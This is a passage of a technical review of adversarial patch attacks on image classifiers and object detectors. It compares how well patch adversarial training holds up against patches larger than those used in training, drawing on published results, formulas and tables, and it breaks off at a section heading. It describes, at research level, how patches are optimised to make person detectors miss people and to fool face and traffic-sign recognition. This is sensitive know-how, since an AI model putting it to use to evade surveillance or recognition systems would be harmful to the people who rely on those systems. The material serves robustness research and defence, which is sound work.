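# How models trained against small adversarial patches perform against larger ones

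## Adversarial patches, patch training and the size budget

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes a picture and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. An object detector has the harder task of finding every object in the picture, drawing a rectangle (the bounding box) around each one, and attaching a label and a confidence score. Both make errors that a person would not make, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately. One way is to use an adversarial patch, which is a visible, bounded block of pixels, often printable as a sticker, whose colours the attacker has chosen to make the model fail.

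In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put an adversarial sticker on a table next to a banana. A standard classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Most earlier attacks had made faint changes to every pixel of one particular image. A patch attacker doesn't try to hide the change, and can set the pixels inside the patch to any value. Even a small patch can fool an undefended model. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with patches covering 3% of the image. The model misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 95.5% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories.

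Attackers usually want a detector to miss an object. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked YOLOv2, which divides an image into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell, each with a score for how likely it is to contain any object. They tuned a patch to lower these scores and pasted it onto every person in a set of street photographs. The share of people detected fell from 100% to 26%. A patch of random noise lowered it only to 87%, so most of the drop came from the patch's pattern rather than from what it covered.

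### The patched image and the training objective

Let x be the clean image, a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a mask m, a grid of the same dimensions with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the patch content d. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) x + m d

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Outside the patch, 1 − m equals 1 and the original pixel stays. Inside, it equals 0 and the content d takes over. Moving the block of ones around in m moves the patch, and the number of ones is the patch's area.

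Patch adversarial training shows the model images of this sort while it learns, with patches optimised against the model in its current state. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. Let f(x; w) be the output of a classifier with weights w, let y be the correct label, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on y. Training looks for the weights that

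minimise over w: E[ max over m and d of L( f((1 − m) x + m d; w), y ) ] + E[ L( f(x; w), y ) ]

where E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the worst position and the worst content for this image and these weights. The outer minimum is the defender's. The last term is the ordinary loss on clean pictures, which keeps the model accurate when nobody is attacking it.

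*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure for detectors, with a detector's loss in place of L and a patch in some of the bounding boxes. The patch adds to the original pixels rather than replacing them, and in the main experiments no pixel value may change by more than 64/255, about a quarter of the full range.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so training approximates it. One step in the set-up of Rao and colleagues runs like this:

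1. The program draws a batch of 100 images and leaves half of them clean.
2. On each of the others it places an 8 by 8 square of random pixel values, somewhere outside the central 10 by 10 region where the object tends to be.
3. It runs the patched image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find how the loss would respond to each pixel in the patch.
4. It nudges every patch pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. (In location-optimised patch training it also tries sliding the patch two pixels at a time.)
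5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for 25 rounds and keeps the version with the highest loss.
6. Only now does it change the weights, once, to lower the loss on the clean and patched images together.

The next batch gets new patches, built against the new weights. This takes a lot of computation, with 25 rounds of attack for every weight update. Patches of random noise take less, but training on them does not work. Rao and colleagues also trained a model this way, and optimised patches at random positions still caused it to misclassify 99.7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

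The inner maximum is taken over the patch's position and content, but not its size. In the run just described, every mask is an 8 by 8 square, and the objective does not reward the model for resisting a 12 by 12 patch. This fixed size is the training budget, given as a share of the image or, for detectors, of the object's bounding box. The size ratio is the area of the test patch divided by the area of the training patch, so a ratio of 1 means that the attacker uses the size the model trained on.

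The ratio of test patch size to training patch size can differ a good deal between similar tests. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) used rectangular occlusion training with rectangles covering about 10% of each face photograph but only about 5% of each traffic-sign image, then tested both models with patches covering 5 to 25% of the image. A test patch covering 20% of the image therefore has a ratio of 2 for the faces and about 4 for the signs.

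### Pixels, edges and areas

Papers state patch size in at least four ways, and the choice changes how large an increase appears to be. An 8 by 8 patch on a 32 by 32 image covers 64 of 1,024 pixels, or 6.25%, and a 10 by 10 patch covers 9.8%. The two extra pixels per side make the patch's area 1.56 times as large. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports these two sizes for patch-trained models. For ImageNet, it instead gives a "noise percentage" of 0.06 to 0.1, which presumably means 6 to 10% of the image.

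A patch's area grows with the square of its edge length, and the two are easy to confuse when a paper reports patch size. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence that masks parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions, includes a test with a 112 by 112 patch on a 224 by 224 image. The paper describes this patch as half of the image size, which is true of its edge length, but it covers a quarter of the image's area.

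With detectors there is a further complication, because people and cars appear at all scales and the patch has to scale with them. Li and colleagues set the patch's edge to a fraction λ of the diagonal of the bounding box. For a box of width a and height b, a square patch then covers this share of the box:

λ² (a² + b²) / (a b)

A box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, roughly the shape of a standing person, has a diagonal of 223.6 pixels. At λ = 0.2, the patch has an edge of 44.7 pixels and an area of 2,000 square pixels, which is 10% of the box. A patch with an edge 1.5 times as long covers 22.5% of the box, a size ratio of 2.25. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) also uses the diagonal, but it reports relative patch size as a ratio of edges, so readers must square its figures to compare them with area ratios. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time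 Object Detectors* (2026) sets patch size relative to the shorter side of the box, using 50% in the main tests and 25% and 75% in an appendix.

| Edge of the patch | Share of a 100 by 100 box | Share of a 100 by 200 box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of the diagonal | 8% | 10% |
| 0.3 of the diagonal | 18% | 22.5% |
| 25% of the shorter side | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% of the shorter side | 25% | 12.5% |
| 75% of the shorter side | 56.3% | 28.1% |

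As the box gets longer and thinner, the patch's share of its area goes up under the diagonal rule and down under the shorter-side rule. A detector study's training budget, measured by area, therefore varies with box shape, and a single figure describes only boxes of a typical shape. Even that figure may need correcting if only part of the patch is used. Li and colleagues train with λ at about 0.28, which gives a patch covering 20% of the 100 by 200 box. But they cut each patch into small squares and keep only the half to which the loss is most sensitive, so the patch alters about 10% of the box.

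### Gradual decline and collapse

Classifier studies usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Robust error is the share it gets wrong. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, whose definition varies between papers. Detector studies report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Plotting either measure against patch size for one fixed model shows how its performance changes beyond the training budget.

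In a gradual decline, robust accuracy falls by moderate steps as the patch grows, for example 80%, 71%, 60% and 50% at four evenly spaced sizes. In a collapse, most of the remaining robust accuracy is lost over a small increase in size, as in 80%, 78%, 75% and 20%. Certified defences provide real examples of both shapes. For each image it counts as safe, a certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given size can change the answer. On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* certifies 46.1% of images against a 64 by 64 pixel patch (8% of the picture) and still certifies 20.5% against a 112 by 112 patch (25%). Two earlier certified defences in the same comparison drop quickly and certify no images by the time the patch reaches 96 by 96 pixels (18%). These results only illustrate the shapes, because *PatchCleanser* adjusts its masks to the patch size it expects, and a patch-trained model cannot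 make such an adjustment once training is over.

Distinguishing between possible shapes of the accuracy curve requires testing several patch sizes. Testing only two, such as 8 by 8 and 10 by 10, shows how much accuracy the model lost between them, but not whether accuracy drops sharply at slightly larger sizes.

Collapse in this sense happens to a finished model at test time. Li and colleagues use "training collapse" for a different problem, in which training on large patches converges slowly and yields a model with little robustness. "Training failure" is a better name for that, because the cause is how the model learned rather than the size of the patch it is later tested on.

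### Why a larger patch cannot be a weaker attack

One part of the answer follows from logic alone. Suppose that the attacker may tailor the patch to each image, and that some small patch, with mask m and content d, fools the model on image x. Now give the attacker a bigger mask M that contains all of m. The attacker can keep d where the small patch was and fill the rest of the big patch with the original pixels of x:

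D = m d + (1 − m) x

Putting M and D into the patch formula gives (1 − M) x + M D. Because M is 1 wherever m is 1, this simplifies to (1 − m) x + m d, the same image that fooled the model before. The large patch can therefore produce any image the small one can, so the true worst-case robust accuracy of a fixed model can never rise as the patch grows. This still holds if we cap how much each pixel can change, as Li and colleagues do, because the copied pixels do not change.

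Xiang and colleagues use the same fact from the defender's side. A proof of robustness against a large patch also applies to a small one, because the large patch covers the small one. The reverse does not follow, so robustness to every 8 by 8 patch does not guarantee robustness to 9 by 9 patches.

By this argument, accuracy under attack cannot rise as the patch grows, but it could stay flat for a long stretch, decline gradually or collapse one pixel past the training budget. It eventually reaches zero for every model, because an attacker whose patch fills the frame can replace the image with a picture of something else. Experiments are needed to measure the patch size at which accuracy reaches zero and how steeply it falls.

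Measured curves do sometimes rise with patch size, for reasons that fall outside the argument.

The first is the universal patch, a single patch meant to work on many images. Because its content is the same on every image, it cannot copy the pixels it covers, and the construction above does not work. A larger universal patch will usually do more harm, but this is not guaranteed. The size at which the attacker optimised the patch may also matter. *Area is all you need* (2023), a study of patches printed on T-shirts, optimised one patch at 30% of the bounding box and a separate one at 20%, in case shrinking the first had weakened it for reasons unrelated to its area. Thys and colleagues scaled their patch up and down at random during optimisation, which should make it less sensitive to size. If enlarging an existing universal patch weakens the attack, the most likely explanation is that its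 content does not suit the new size, and the model may be no safer than before.

The argument can also fail when patch positions are restricted, because it needs every permitted position of the small patch to lie inside a permitted position of the large one. If patches must stay off the object and the free strip around it is ten pixels wide, an 11 by 11 patch does not fit. In Rao and colleagues' results on German traffic signs, the robust error of an undefended model rose with patch size but dipped slightly at 11 by 11. They suggest that a patch this large had less room to move. Counting the possible placements gives 84 for the 11 by 11 patch and 336 for an 8 by 8 patch. But their border was exactly 11 pixels wide, and every permitted 8 by 8 position lies inside a permitted 11 by 11 one. The true worst case therefore cannot have improved, so the dip must come from the search missing attacks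 that existed.

Many such oddities arise from imperfect optimisation, since every experiment uses the strongest patch its search finds, which may not be the strongest one possible. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) explains that certification gives a lower bound on a model's true robustness, while a heuristic attack gives an upper bound. An 8 by 8 colour patch has 192 values to set and an 11 by 11 patch has 363, so a number of search rounds that is enough for the smaller patch may be too few for the larger one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, points out that an attack with a larger budget is strictly stronger, so if its success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. It also recommends plotting accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero, and using adaptive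 attacks, which are optimised against the defended model itself.

An imperfect patch search can only overestimate robust accuracy. Low robust accuracy at a given patch size is therefore reliable, because the attack found patches that work, but high accuracy may mean only that the search missed them. If accuracy stays flat as the patch grows, the model may be robust, or the search may have become less effective at larger sizes. A steep drop may be exaggerated if the attack was too weak at the training size, because the accuracy measured there would be too high.

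## The case that protection extends beyond the training size

The best evidence that patch training protects against patches larger than those used in training comes from Wu and colleagues. They trained classifiers on one patch size and tested them on five. On both of their datasets, the models kept most of their accuracy against patches well above the training size.

Wu and colleagues wanted a defence against attacks on physical objects, such as eyeglass frames whose printed pattern fools face recognition, or stickers on a stop sign. In these attacks, the attacker covers part of the scene and can choose the shape and position of that part, but must keep it small to avoid attention. The researchers therefore fixed the size of their training patch and let its position and content vary. They assumed the attacker would change only about 5% of the scene, so any protection their method gives against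 a patch covering 20% is a by-product.

### How the rectangular occlusion attack works

The training patch is a rectangle of fixed dimensions. For each training image, the program first looks for a damaging position and then for damaging content:

1. It paints a plain mid-grey rectangle over one corner of the image, runs the network and records the loss.
2. It moves the rectangle along and repeats this until it has scanned the whole image. The rectangle moves 5 pixels at a time on the face photographs, which are 224 by 224 pixels, and 2 at a time on the traffic signs, which are 32 by 32.
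3. It keeps the position with the highest loss.
4. With the position now fixed, it takes 30 or 50 gradient steps, nudging the pixels inside the rectangle to raise the loss.

No pixel may change by more than half the full range of values, which is enough to reach any colour if the steps start from the grey fill.

The training attack uses a grey rectangle to choose the patch's position because this saves time. A 100 by 50 rectangle has 875 possible positions inside a face photograph at 5-pixel spacing. Running 50 gradient steps at each would take nearly 44,000 passes through the network for a single image, whereas the two-stage search takes about 925. But the grey rectangle does the most harm where it hides the most useful content, and an optimised patch might do more harm somewhere else. The training attack is therefore weaker than the true worst case, even at its own size.

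Wu and colleagues also tried a cheaper way of choosing the position. They compute once how strongly the loss responds to each pixel of the clean image, and then score every candidate rectangle R by

s(R) = sum over pixels i in R of (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

A high score means that small changes inside R would affect the loss a lot. The program tries the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. The paper calls this gradient-based search and the full scan exhaustive search.

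The rest is ordinary adversarial training, with five passes through the data. The rectangle measures 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels on faces (10.0% or 9.8% of the image) and 10 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels on signs (4.9% or 4.8%). Combining the two shapes with two search methods gives four face models, all trained with 50 gradient steps. There are eight sign models because each combination has a 30-step and a 50-step version.

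### Faces: a plateau and then a collapse

Wu and colleagues built a face classifier to distinguish ten people. They replaced the last layers of a network already trained on a large face collection, then used 3,178 photographs for training and 922 for validation.

The test attack differs from the training attack in several ways. It uses a square universal patch and is targeted, meaning that the patch must make the classifier name one particular wrong person. The patch was optimised on 27 photographs, three of each of the other nine people, in 20 passes with 100 steps per image, and was placed at a random position and angle. Accuracy was then measured on validation photographs of the nine people. This was repeated for patches covering 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% of the image, which correspond to size ratios of about 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

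| Test patch | Undefended face model | 100 by 50, exhaustive search | 100 by 50, gradient search | 70 by 70, exhaustive search | 70 by 70, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30 | 99.30 | 99.53 | 99.41 | 98.83 |
| 5% | 80.69 | 98.70 | 98.41 | 98.37 | 97.51 |
| 10% | 41.21 | 97.83 | 96.75 | 97.29 | 96.31 |
| 15% | 19.41 | 97.18 | 87.42 | 96.53 | 93.82 |
| 20% | 9.76 | 81.24 | 57.48 | 63.23 | 92.19 |
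| 25% | 5.75 | 24.19 | 24.62 | 44.14 | 31.34 |

The trained models perform very well against patches covering up to 15% of the image, and these results alone would suggest that patch size hardly matters. At 15%, one and a half times the area used in training, all four trained models stay above 87% accuracy, while the undefended model drops to 19%. The training barely reduces accuracy on clean photographs.

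The 100 by 50 model with exhaustive search then drops from 97.18% accuracy to 81.24% at twice the training area, and to 24.19% at two and a half times. In that last step the patch grows from about 100 by 100 pixels (20% of the image) to 112 by 112 (25%), and the model loses 70% of its remaining accuracy, which is a collapse in the sense used here. The 70 by 70 model with gradient search also collapses, and by more percentage points, from 92.19% to 31.34%. The other two models start to lose accuracy earlier and lose it over two steps.

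Some of these models lose most of their benefit when the patch size reaches 25%. The 100 by 50 model with exhaustive search beats the undefended model by 71 percentage points at 20% but by only 18 at 25%, where a model trained on faint noise over the whole image does almost as well. The undefended model scores 5.75% at that size, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten people, because the patch pushes its answers towards one wrong name.

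Wu and colleagues write in their main text that their face model stays "highly robust" when the patch covers 20% of the image. Two of their four models support this, with accuracies of 92.19% and 81.24%. The other two score 63.23% and 57.48%, far above the undefended 9.76%, but the patch still causes errors on more than a third of the photographs. The statement also doesn't cover the next larger patch size, at which accuracy collapses. The full figures are in an appendix, but a reader of the main text alone would get too favourable an impression.

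### Why the four face models disagree

All four models trained on patches of nearly the same area, but their scores against 20% patches differ by up to 35 points. With around 850 test photographs, random variation in which photographs were chosen would explain only a few points of that difference.

The design of the training rectangle doesn't consistently explain the gap either. At 20%, the long rectangle does 18 points better than the square with exhaustive search, but 35 points worse with gradient search. At 25%, the square does better under both methods, and the best model at 20% is no longer the best. In tests with eyeglass frames, Wu and colleagues found that the rectangle's dimensions made little difference if its area stayed about the same and the training attack ran for enough steps, but that doesn't hold for these larger patches.

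A more likely explanation is luck in the training, the attack or both. Each figure in the table appears to rest on one universal patch, optimised once for one target person, so the 92.19% could come from a model that really does resist patches of twice the training area or from an unusually weak patch. Testing several patches per size, with different starting points and target people, would show which. Until someone runs that test, it is sensible to assume that these models begin to fail when the patch covers somewhere between 15% and 25% of the image.

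The low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones, for the reason given earlier. All four models score below 45% at a patch size of 25%, so their failure at that size is well established for this dataset.

### Traffic signs: a gradual decline to five times the training area

The sign classifier is a much smaller network, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, that distinguishes 16 kinds of American road sign. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,509 images and validated it on 1,148. On signs, the same five test sizes correspond to size ratios of about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so this is the more demanding test by that measure.

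| Sign model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.38 | 75.87 | 58.62 | 40.68 | 33.10 | 22.47 |
| 7 by 7, gradient search, 30 steps | 94.69 | 90.68 | 88.41 | 81.79 | 72.30 | 58.71 |
| Lowest of the eight trained models | 87.08 | 82.49 | 75.96 | 70.99 | 60.10 | 49.74 |
| Highest of the eight trained models | 96.42 | 93.90 | 90.42 | 81.79 | 72.30 | 58.71 |

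The strongest evidence that protection extends to larger patches comes from the 7 by 7 model with gradient search, which still classifies 58.71% of the signs correctly when the patch has five times the area it trained on. Its lead over the undefended model is 15 points at the training size, 41 points at three times that size, and 36 points at five times. By this measure, training on small patches helps more against large patches than against small ones, partly because the undefended model loses little accuracy at the 5% patch size.

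The eight models' results also vary much less than those of the four face models. At 25%, all eight score between 49.74% and 58.71%, although they differ in the rectangle's shape, the search method and the number of steps. The largest drop is about 20 points, from 69.86% to 49.74%, and most are closer to 10.

The decline does speed up. The 7 by 7 model loses 2 points as the patch grows from 5% to 10% of the image, then 7, 9 and 14 points over the next three steps. The test ends at 25%, so accuracy could still collapse at 30 or 35%. Unlike on faces, the protection also lowers clean accuracy here, from 98.38% to 94.69% for this model and to 87.08% for the worst of the eight.

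### Why one method gives two curves

In the same paper, with the same training method and the same kind of attack, protection holds steady and then collapses on faces but declines gradually on signs. The ratio of attack patch size to training patch size cannot explain the difference, since the face models fail at a ratio of 2.5 and the sign models hold up at 5. The share of the image that the patch covers cannot explain it either, because at 25% the face models score between 24% and 44% and the sign models between 50% and 59%. A rule such as "protection lasts until twice the training area" would be wrong for one of the two datasets.

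One possible reason is that the sign models faced a weaker attack. The sign attack used 15 images and 5 passes to optimise each patch, compared with 27 images and 20 passes for the face attack. At 100 steps per image on each pass, that is 7,500 steps for a sign patch and 54,000 for a face patch. A face patch also has far more room for a harmful pattern, with 37,632 colour values to set at 25% of the image, against 768 for a sign patch. The results for the undefended models fit this explanation. With a 25% patch, the undefended sign model keeps 22.47% accuracy, about four times as much as the undefended face model. If the sign attack is weak at large sizes, the sign curve slopes gently partly because of how the models were tested.

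The type of image may matter too. A sign's outline and colour are visible from almost any part of it, so a patch over one quarter often leaves enough to identify the sign, unless it hides the only digit that distinguishes two speed limits. Recognising a face may depend more on a few regions. In Wu and colleagues' examples of their training attack on faces, the rectangle falls on the eyes and upper lip, which they note also makes the person harder for humans to recognise.

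The face experiments include no control in which a blank square covers the same area, so the results don't show how much of the harm comes from hiding the face and how much from the pattern. *PatchCleanser* provides a rough comparison. Its tests of different patch sizes use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate. With masks large enough for a patch covering a quarter of the image, the defence still labels more than 80% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when the masks are sized for a 192 by 192 patch, which covers 73% of the picture. Since a classifier can still work with a quarter of the image hidden, it is less likely that hidden content alone explains a fall to 24% on faces, though the network, the images and the defence are all different.

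### How demanding the test attack was

Within each table only the patch size changes, so those comparisons isolate the effect of size. Between training and testing, however, the kind of attack changes too. The training attack tailors the rectangle's content to each image and chooses a harmful position, while the test attack uses a single patch for every image and places it at random. A test patch with twice the training area is therefore larger but otherwise weaker, which may account for some of the apparent protection against larger patches.

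The test is mild at small patch sizes, since even the undefended models correctly classify 80.69% of faces and 75.87% of signs when a patch covers 5% of the image. The image-specific patches of Xiang and colleagues covered only 3% of the image and made an undefended ImageNet classifier fail almost every time. The datasets and networks differ, but a gap this wide suggests that image-specific patches would also lower the trained models' accuracy at every patch size, and could cause it to collapse at a smaller size.

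Using a targeted attack probably also raises the scores, because the attacker has to produce one particular wrong answer, whereas any wrong answer counts as success in an untargeted attack. *RADAP* (2023), a study of patch defences for face recognition, tests a model trained by the method of Wu and colleagues against both kinds of attack. With stickers on the face, the model's accuracy is 63.73% when the attacker tries to impersonate a particular person and 24.58% when any error will do. With randomly placed rectangles, the figures are 50.15% and 30.77%. The plateau in the face sweep would probably have been lower or shorter under an untargeted attack.

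These caveats don't invalidate the comparison between trained and undefended models, since both faced the same procedure, but they do limit what the plateau can establish. The evidence that a patch-trained model keeps 97% accuracy at one and a half times its training size comes from one universal, targeted attack on ten people.

### Later tests of the same training

Other researchers have since used the method as a baseline, mostly against attacks that differ from a square patch in more than size. Their results help show how far the protection extends.

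Wu and colleagues tested other shapes and reported that the training carried over to triangles, a heart and a mixture of small shapes. The heart covers 8% of the face and the eyeglass frames 6.5%, both less than the 10% covered by the training rectangle, although they call the largest of these shapes suspiciously big. For faces, then, these results are evidence about shape and not about larger areas.

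Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), two of whom had worked on the original method, report in *FACESEC* that it gives an 80% improvement in robustness against eyeglass frames but fails against an adversarial face mask, a grid of coloured cells fitted over the lower face. Each cell has a single colour, so the attacker controls much less detail than with a patch whose pixels can each be set separately. The mask also has a different shape and always covers the mouth and nose. Any of these differences might explain the failure, as might a larger area, so the result doesn't show at what size a square patch would succeed.

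The results in *RADAP* are worse. Its test uses 112 by 112 pixel photographs of 100 people, with patches optimised for each image over 100 steps. The table gives the share of faces each model still recognises when any error counts as a success for the attacker.

| Model | No patch | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.43 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 14.12 |
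| Trained with rectangles | 80.07 | 3.15 | 24.58 | 1.20 | 30.77 |

The training still helps against stickers and random rectangles, though much less than in the original paper, and clean accuracy is 9 points lower. It is nearly useless against glasses. The original models resisted glasses well, so a lack of protection against larger areas is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The stronger attack, the larger number of people and the different network could all contribute. The high plateau in the original face test may therefore not carry over to a harder recognition task, even with a patch of the same size.

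Testing the effect of size alone on a patch-trained classifier would mean repeating the original sweep with a stronger attack and keeping the patches square. Rao and colleagues, the other early source of patch-trained classifiers, compared patch sizes on an undefended model. They chose 8 by 8 patches for their later experiments because the error on CIFAR-10 had roughly levelled off by that size. That is a reasonable way to choose a training patch, but an undefended model's failure at 8 by 8 doesn't show how a trained model would perform at 12 by 12.

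## The case that protection fails against larger patches

The best evidence that a small increase in patch size can remove much of the protection comes from Guesmi and colleagues, who tested patch-trained classifiers at two patch sizes. When the patch grew from 8 by 8 to 10 by 10 pixels, 1.56 times the area, the attack success rate against a patch-trained model rose from 40.39% to 57.86%. Wu and colleagues' best face model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy over a similar increase in patch size. Losses have been much larger for detectors, although most of those tested had not been trained on patches.

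### Two patch sizes on patch-trained classifiers

Guesmi and colleagues study quantised networks, which store numbers with fewer bits so they can run on small devices. They compare a full-precision model, one trained with the rounding in place, and one rounded only after training. They trained each kind once in the ordinary way and once with patch adversarial training, following Rao and colleagues. The attack, LAVAN, optimises one patch over many randomly chosen images and positions. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender.

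| Test patch | Full precision, ordinary training | Full precision, patch-trained | Rounded during training, patch-trained | Rounded after training, patch-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 88.17 | 40.39 | 40.56 | 45.44 |
| 10 by 10 | 92.33 | 57.86 | 56.77 | 60.60 |
| 8 by 8, 4-bit patch | 89.92 | 62.10 | 71.42 | 75.16 |
| 10 by 10, 2-bit patch | 91.18 | 65.30 | 78.34 | 81.09 |

In the first two rows, all three patch-trained models become easier to attack by 15 to 17 points, so the effect is not limited to one model. Adding two pixels per side is a small change that an attacker with a sticker could easily make.

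The ordinary full-precision model loses only 4 points over the same step, but the small patch already fools it on 88% of images, which leaves few for the larger patch to affect. It is fairer to count only the images on which the 8 by 8 attack failed. The larger patch fools the ordinary full-precision model on 35% of these and the patch-trained one on 29%. The order reverses for the two rounded models, at about 15% with ordinary training and about 28% with patch training. By this measure, patch-trained models are not consistently more sensitive to patch size than other models.

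Patch training still helps against larger patches. On the full-precision model, it lowers the attack success rate by 34 points against 10 by 10 patches, compared with 48 points against 8 by 8 patches. That is a substantial loss of protection, but calling it a failure would be an overstatement. Two sizes are also too few to tell a gradual decline from a collapse. The supplement tests sizes from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12, and the success rate rises from 86.43% to 95.56%, but the model in that test had no patch training.

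### The missing training size

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the size of the patches used in training, so the size ratio is uncertain. If Guesmi and colleagues kept the 8 by 8 patches of Rao and colleagues, the second row of the table has a ratio of 1.56 and tests the model against patches larger than those it trained on. But they may have trained on both sizes, or trained a separate model for each. Both rows would then have a ratio of 1, and the increase would show only that larger patches are harder to resist even for a model trained on them.

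The paper is unclear about whether the model was trained on 10 by 10 patches. An overview table lists "patch size" among the things to which patch training overfits, which suggests that 10 by 10 patches were new to the model. In the results, however, only the rows where the patch's precision changes are labeled "unseen". It seems more likely that the model was trained on 8 by 8 patches, the size used in the method the paper cites, but this is a guess.

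Accuracy can fall steeply with patch size even inside the training range. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers on patches covering 1 to 25% of the image, while a second network learned to produce the patches. They then attacked the classifiers with patches made using Brown and colleagues' method. In the harder of their two tests, apparently the one with patches optimised against the defended model, a VGG-19 classifier's accuracy was 41.0% against patches covering 10% of the image and 14.7% against patches covering 25%. The accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger network, fell from 60.7% to 35.0%.

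A drop in performance between two patch sizes is therefore weak evidence that the training patch was too small. The 10 by 10 result lacks a control, which would be a second model trained only on 10 by 10 patches. If that model also failed on about 58% of images, the mismatch between training and test sizes would explain none of the increase in failures, and if it failed on only 40%, the mismatch would explain all of it.

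### "Unseen" patches that differ in more than size

Guesmi and colleagues base their strongest conclusion about overfitting on another test. They attacked a patch-trained classifier with patches that differed from the training patches in structure, scale and quantisation. The attack success rate rose from 51.4% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.4% to 78.5% on ImageNet. Both increases are larger than the one between 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 patches, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of size because three things changed at once.

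Quantisation could account for most of it, judging by the third row of the table above. With the patch still 8 by 8, a change to 4-bit precision raises the success rate against the full-precision model from 40.39% to 62.10%. That is a rise of 22 points, compared with 17 for the larger patch. Against the two rounded models, the change in precision raises the success rate by about 30 points, nearly twice as much as the change in size.

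This row also casts doubt on the size comparison. An attacker with full precision could also use the 4-bit patch of 8 by 8 pixels. If only the patch changed between the two rows, the strongest 8 by 8 attack on the full-precision model must succeed at least 62.10% of the time, so the reported 40.39% is too low. The best 8 by 8 patch in the table would then do more harm than the ordinary 10 by 10 patch. Taking the more successful patch at each size gives 62.10% and 65.30%, a difference of about 3 points. The true difference could be larger, since the search may have missed strong patches at both sizes, but these results don't establish that it is 17 points.

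Changing the structure of an attack can also make it much more successful, even when the total patch area stays the same. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested a VGG-16 classifier that had been trained by the method of Rao and colleagues to withstand a single square patch. The test used PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, and an attack that selects pieces from a library of harmful textures and learns where to place them. With one patch covering up to 10% of the image, the attack succeeded 34.2% of the time. With the same total area divided among four patches, it succeeded 79.5% of the time. Someone who knew only that a new kind of patch had defeated the model might well have blamed its size.

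### A remedy that still needs an adaptive attack

Guesmi and colleagues propose their own training method, QADT-R, to address this overfitting. It creates training patches inside quantised models, randomly switches the classifier's precision during training, and perturbs the gradients. With the "unseen" patches, attack success rates against it rise only slightly, from 28.5% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.1% to 35.4% on ImageNet. If those numbers are right, a different training procedure can remove nearly all of the weakness, including any part due to size.

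The gradient step is the reason for caution. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which normally tells the training program how to change the weights. QADT-R replaces it with

g′ = g + α ( β g / ‖g‖ + ε + γ ξ )

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, ξ is random noise, and the other symbols are constants. The β term lengthens the gradient without turning it, the ε term adds a tiny constant for numerical stability, and the noise pushes the gradient in a random direction. The program does this on half of the training steps. The stated aim is to make it harder for attackers to optimise patches.

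That aim is not quite the same as making harmful patches rare. An attacker usually finds a patch by following gradients, and a defence can make these uninformative while leaving the harmful patches in place. We would expect a standard gradient attack to have a low success rate whether harmful patches are rare or just hard to find with gradients. Guesmi and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack on QADT-R, so their results don't show which is the case.

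Some evidence favours the method. The gradient step adds noise only during training, so an attacker with a copy of the finished model can compute its true gradients. When Guesmi and colleagues left this step out, the attack success rate on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model rose only from 24.8% to 27.6%, and from 26.4% to 31.8% with unseen patches. Most of the apparent protection must therefore come from the other two parts. They call the gradient step the most important, but in their tables the success rate rises most when the special training patches are left out. However, rounding a network's numbers also distorts its gradients, which they give as a reason quantised models resist faint pixel noise, so the worry about distorted gradients is not limited to the gradient step.

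The results also differ between tables. The full method's success rate on 32-bit CIFAR-10 is 28.5% in the main comparison and 24.8% in the test that removes its parts one by one. At 2 bits, the rate falls to 19.3% in the main comparison but rises to 31.3% in the other test. The two may use different networks, but Guesmi and colleagues don't explain the difference, so a reader can't tell whether low precision raises or lowers the success rate.

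An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a good check on QADT-R's near-immunity to unseen patches. Cosgrove and colleagues used one called Sparse-RS, which alters the patch at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It fooled their patch-trained VGG-16 on 75.4% of the images that the model had classified correctly, compared with 99.6% without patch training. Until someone runs a comparable attack on QADT-R at several patch sizes, its result is only promising.

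### A detector defence that fails when the patch grows

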